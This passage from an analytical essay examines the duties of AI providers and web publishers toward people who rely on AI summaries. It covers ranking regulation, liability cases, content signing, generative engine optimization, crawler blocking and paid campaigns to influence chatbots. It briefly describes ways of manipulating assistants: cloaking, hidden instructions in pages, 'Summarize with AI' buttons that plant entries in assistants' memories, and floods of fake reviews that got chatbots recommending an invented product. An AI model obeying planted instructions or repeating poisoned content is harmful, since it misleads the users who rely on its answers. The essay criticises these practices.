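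The fair ranking requirement covers how Google chooses and places unpaid results, including those inside AI summaries. The CMA's second *Notice under section 19(1)*, dated 17 June, bars Google from favouring publishers that advertise with it and requires it to judge its own services by the same criteria as others'. Google must also give at least 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to. New search features get up to six months' relief from the rule about Google's own services. The Professional Publishers Association criticised this relief as "too much room" in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*. Neither requirement covers slanted system prompts or protects ChatGPT users.

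Courts have begun to rule on cases brought by the subjects of false AI answers, with mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT answered a journalist's question about a lawsuit with a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim by Grok about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

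In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on its chatbot's mistaken account of bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The resident's claim would be weaker than Moffatt's, because her assistant was describing someone else's report and she may not have paid to use it.

None of these cases involved deliberate alteration. A warning that an assistant makes mistakes shouldn't protect a provider that slanted the answer on purpose, because readers wouldn't learn of that risk from it. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and could help people injured by a defective AI system. It doesn't treat information itself as a product, so it's unclear whether the directive covers a false summary.

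### Objections to disclosure

Google told the CMA that information about factuality would help no publishers except bad actors trying to game its systems. The worry is reasonable for detailed ranking rules, because firms that write pages for AI would study them closely. Manipulators can also read any 30-day notice given to publishers. But knowing the date of a model update, or who owns a cited website, would help them very little. Secrecy hasn't kept manipulators out either, as Liu and colleagues showed with a $14 purchase. Providers can give the most sensitive details to auditors in confidence, much as Google will send the CMA detailed figures and publish only a summary or an edited version.

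Another complaint, that hardly anyone reads disclosures, matters less for public records, because a few readers can help everyone else. A handful of users read Grok's prompt in February 2025, and everyone benefited when xAI removed the line. The European Commission warns about "banner blindness", and Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that people either ignore complex explanations or trust a system more because it offers one. A notice attached to a private answer has only one possible reader, so it has to be short and specific enough to be worth her attention, such as "Only three pages cover this question, and the utility owns two of them."

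The most serious objection to a duty of neutrality is that governments will use it to decide what counts as neutral. China's rules on AI services and the US order on "woke" AI both lend this fear some support. Marchal and colleagues recognise the tension with free expression and suggest a market in which people choose assistants with different approaches, with clear labels and independent tests. A reader who knowingly chose a conservative or socialist assistant would not be a victim of silent manipulation, but she would still need to know that nobody had changed it since.

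The law can require providers to disclose changes without settling any political dispute. Such a rule applies equally to a slant for or against the utility, and regulators can enforce it without ruling on how dangerous lead is. The UK's ranking rules are harder to keep neutral because somebody has to judge whether Google's criteria are "objective".

Governments can also ask for changes, so a disclosure rule should cover their requests. Google has published counts of government requests to remove content since 2010. Providers could do the same for requests to alter what an assistant tells people, and publish the wording of each request where the law allows it.

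## What sources owe to readers who will never visit them

An assistant would still be summarising pages that other people wrote even if its provider disclosed every change to it. Those people used to write mainly for visitors. A newspaper could put a correction at the top of an article, and a campaign group could name its funder at the bottom, where anyone who opened the page could see it. An assistant may take only two sentences from the middle. The publisher doesn't learn which two, and the reader may never find out who wrote them.

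Some sites now have hardly any human readers. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, built a group of websites for the Israeli government. Most of them average a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), because their main intended audience is chatbots.

### Whether publishing invites strangers to rely

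The laboratory that tested the forty taps can owe the resident something even though it has never met her and she may never open its report. On Hinchman's account, telling people something invites them to trust it, and publishing a report extends that invitation to anyone who comes across it.

Courts have long considered how much a publisher owes to strangers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified a company's false balance sheet, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make the accountants liable to every possible reader for carelessness, since they would then face claims from "an indeterminate class". He held that they could be liable for fraud. The moral position is probably similar. Every publisher owes strangers honesty, but how much care it owes them depends on how likely they are to rely on its work and how much harm a mistake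 could do. A laboratory whose results tell people whether to drink their water owes more care than a hobbyist who blogs about plumbing.

A publisher that knows machines will excerpt its page can often foresee which excerpts will mislead. If the laboratory's report opens with the average of 4 and leaves the harbour taps to a table on page 17, many summaries will omit them. The laboratory could prevent much of this by writing "Four of forty taps exceeded the limit" in the first paragraph. When the assistant adds the error, the publisher can fairly object that it invited people to read its page and not somebody else's summary.

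### Duties of honesty and duties of care

Honesty requires a publisher to show machines and people the same content. A web server can usually recognise a crawler and send it a different page, a trick known as cloaking. If the utility showed visitors the bad readings but sent crawlers a page without them, a resident who clicked the link would find an accurate report and blame the assistant. The format can differ. Some sites offer language models a simplified guide to the site in a file called llms.txt, which is harmless if it makes the same claims as the pages.

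Hidden instructions break the same duty. So do the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found were planting entries in assistants' memories. A publisher that wants an assistant to call it trustworthy can argue for that in text that people can read.

Duties of care are harder to meet, because a warning only helps these readers if the summary includes it. Each of Parscale's sites carries a legally required statement that Clock Tower X distributes the material for Israel. When Drop Site asked chatbots for the latest news from one of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned this, but Perplexity and Copilot didn't. An assistant has less reason to mention a site's owner when the site is just one source for an answer about Gaza, and NewsGuard found that assistants almost never identified partisan local sites as partisan. A publisher that wants readers to know who pays for it should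 therefore say so in its name or in the first sentence of each article.

Satire needs a label in the text for the same reason. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to eat a small rock every day, a joke from *The Onion*. People who visit *The Onion* know what kind of publication it is, but a copied paragraph lacks that context. Labelling every joke would spoil a lot of satire, so a machine-readable label that assistants respect would be better. Opinion columns are easier to label, because adding "the columnist argues that" to a sentence doesn't spoil it.

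Dates and corrections matter most for pages like the utility's newsletter. The utility should put the year of the tests in the sentence that reports them. If that sentence contains a mistake, the utility should correct it there, at the same web address, because an assistant may never retrieve a separate notice. Even then, the correction can affect only answers that draw on the new version.

### How content signing works

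A publisher can also sign its work so that others can check where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It is best known for photographs and video but also covers documents such as PDFs. If the laboratory signed its report, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The laboratory's software computes a hash of the file, the same kind of fingerprint that a provider could publish for its model.
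2. It adds statements about the file, such as who made it, when, and with what program.
3. It signs the hash and the statements with a secret key that only the laboratory holds. A certificate from an outside authority confirms whose key it is. The signed bundle, called a manifest, usually travels inside the file.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.
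5. If someone edits the file with software that supports the standard, the new version gets its own manifest, which lists the original as an ingredient. If someone edits it any other way, the hash no longer matches.

All of this protects a particular file. A two-sentence summary is a new text with a different hash, so the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. The provider could have its assistant check the signature before reading the report, then sign the summary and list the report as an ingredient. That would protect the resident from a forged report, but she still wouldn't know whether the summary was faithful, because one that left out the four bad taps could also carry a valid signature.

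Exact quotations would keep more of the protection, because software could check that a quoted row appears in the signed file. But a signature doesn't make a page accurate. The utility could sign its newsletter, or even a results page with a hidden instruction inside, though the signature would help prove who had put the instruction there.

### What generative engine optimization achieves

A careful publisher also has a reason to make its pages easy for assistants to find, since an honest report doesn't help the resident if the assistant retrieves something else. Generative engine optimization is sold as a way to do this, but the evidence for it is weaker than its sellers suggest. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and found none that showed a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page in the first place.

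The generative engine optimization industry's favourite figure, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five in various ways. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gives earlier passages more weight. The model was given the page, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting would help an assistant find it. Any gain for one page also left a smaller share for the others. When the researchers added references to the fifth-ranked page, its share more than doubled, while the same change to the first-ranked page cut its share by 30%.

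Later tests were less encouraging. In one benchmark that Martinez describes, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject clearly helped. In another, which included the search step, rewriting the body of a page made assistants about 6% less likely to cite it. Liu and colleagues had more success with their invented concept, but it had no competing pages.

*What Drives AI Citations?* shows how easily a useless technique can look effective. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website, because popular sites are more likely to have such blocks. Relevance still predicted citations within a website, where pages whose best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely received 15.5% more citations. But page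 features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the results of its own searches explained 32%. These comparisons show associations rather than causes.

### Clear writing and covert promotion

The laboratory could reasonably apply this by calling its page "Did the town's tap water meet the lead limit last year?" and answering in the first line. A propagandist could use the same headline, so the technique doesn't separate honest optimization from manipulation. Martinez proposes four tests, all of which a publisher has to pass:

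- The rewritten page keeps the facts and their qualifications.
- Its statistics, reviews and references are genuine.
- It informs readers and contains no hidden commands to the model.
- It discloses any commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

An invented smartwatch easily fails these tests. In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider promote the watch, called the Apollo-9, using software sold openly online. Within hours the insider produced and spread AI-written reviews by fictional customers, and a popular chatbot was soon recommending the watch, according to China Media Project (2026). Three days later, several chatbots were recommending it. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the watch's advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", and that some users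 still got the recommendation a day after CCTV exposed the hoax on national television.

CCTV staged that case, but real companies buy the service too. The Star cites a Chinese media report about a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of several assistants' recommendations. The vendor posted AI-written articles from thousands of accounts. One market research firm valued China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, though that figure includes legitimate work. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, calls such promotion "stealth advertising" because it looks like a neutral answer and carries no label.

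### Israel's paid campaigns

Israel's contract with Clock Tower X is the clearest public example of a government paying to influence chatbots. The firm agreed to provide websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract is worth $46.5 million, but it also covers social media, and the chatbot work's share is unknown. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a partner company built nine sites and tested them on an imitation AI platform. The platform most often picked up material that was factual in tone, well sourced and tightly organised.

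The August 2026 news reports of a $900,000 pilot concern a different contractor, the New York firm Piro, and an organisation called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute published over 100 reports in just over a week, on questions such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* and other coverage linked the institute to the $900,000.

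The documents are less clear. The work order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", allots $400,000 of the money to video production, and doesn't mention chatbots. The Jerusalem Post found a second order, dated July 20, for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative", which sounds more like the institute's reports. The newspaper notes that the filings don't tie either sum entirely to the institute or show that Israel paid in full. The evidence that Piro was aiming at chatbots is circumstantial but fairly strong. In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media reported finding an llms.txt file on the institute's site, and Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Piro's cofounder Daniel Rosenberg told *Politico* that the firm's job was to publish accurate, sourced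 facts and counter misinformation about Israel.

Reporters who looked for an effect got mixed results. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* says Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute in answers to neutral questions. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied on it heavily, but Claude and Gemini did not. Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity didn't use it in similar tests. Results for the Clock Tower X sites were also mixed. Axios and the Washington Examiner couldn't get chatbots to cite them. Drop Site later asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, and got a one-word "Yes" with one of the sites as the top source. These small, informal tests, done at different times, show that chatbots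 sometimes use paid pages in their answers, but not how often, or whether the answers would have been different without them.

The Hanover Institute is a hard case for the four tests. At the foot of every page, it names Piro and the Israeli agency, says it is government-funded, and declines to call itself independent. It cites real sources, and some of its reports contradict Israeli officials. The notice complies with the disclosure rules and gives fair warning to visitors who scroll down, but many other readers remain uninformed. If the publisher expects most people to encounter its work through a chatbot, the foot of the page is the wrong place for the notice. The institute's think-tank name and layout also suggest an independence that it disclaims in small print.

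### Publishers who block AI crawlers

Some publishers would rather not appear in summaries. They can ask crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or they can block the crawlers' connections. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites added restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites mostly left theirs unchanged.

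In these figures, a site counts if it blocks even one crawler, and some crawlers only collect text for training. OpenAI uses different crawlers for training and for search, so a newspaper can block the training crawler and allow the search one. The figures therefore don't show that 60% of good journalism is unavailable to assistants.

There is little direct evidence of how blocking affects answers. Blocking probably matters least for big stories, which many outlets cover, and most in a data void. If the laboratory and the local paper both blocked the assistant, the resident might get her answer from the utility's newsletter. The laboratory and the paper would not have told her anything false, but she would be worse off than if they had let the crawler in.

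Publishers reply that providers created this problem by taking their work and then drawing away their visitors. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the second complaint, since AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites. The first is before the courts, where the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025. A local paper that gives away its reporting on lead may not be able to afford a reporter the next time the utility tests the taps, which would leave assistants with only publicity to retrieve.

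A newspaper that invites readers to rely on its work doesn't have to supply that work free to a company that competes for those readers. If it blocks every crawler, it withdraws the invitation but deceives nobody. The laboratory and the utility have less excuse for blocking crawlers, because they don't depend on advertising and the public needs their results. A utility that blocked crawlers only from its bad results would break its duty of honesty.

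Payment could ease the conflict, and some publishers already license their articles to AI companies. Martinez describes a theoretical model in which citations and compensation together keep authors producing good work. But small newspapers have little bargaining power, and a licence for a national newspaper won't add local reporting on the harbour taps to an AI answer. A local paper that can't get a deal could still let crawlers read its headlines, dates, corrections and a one-sentence statement of each main finding, and keep the rest for subscribers.
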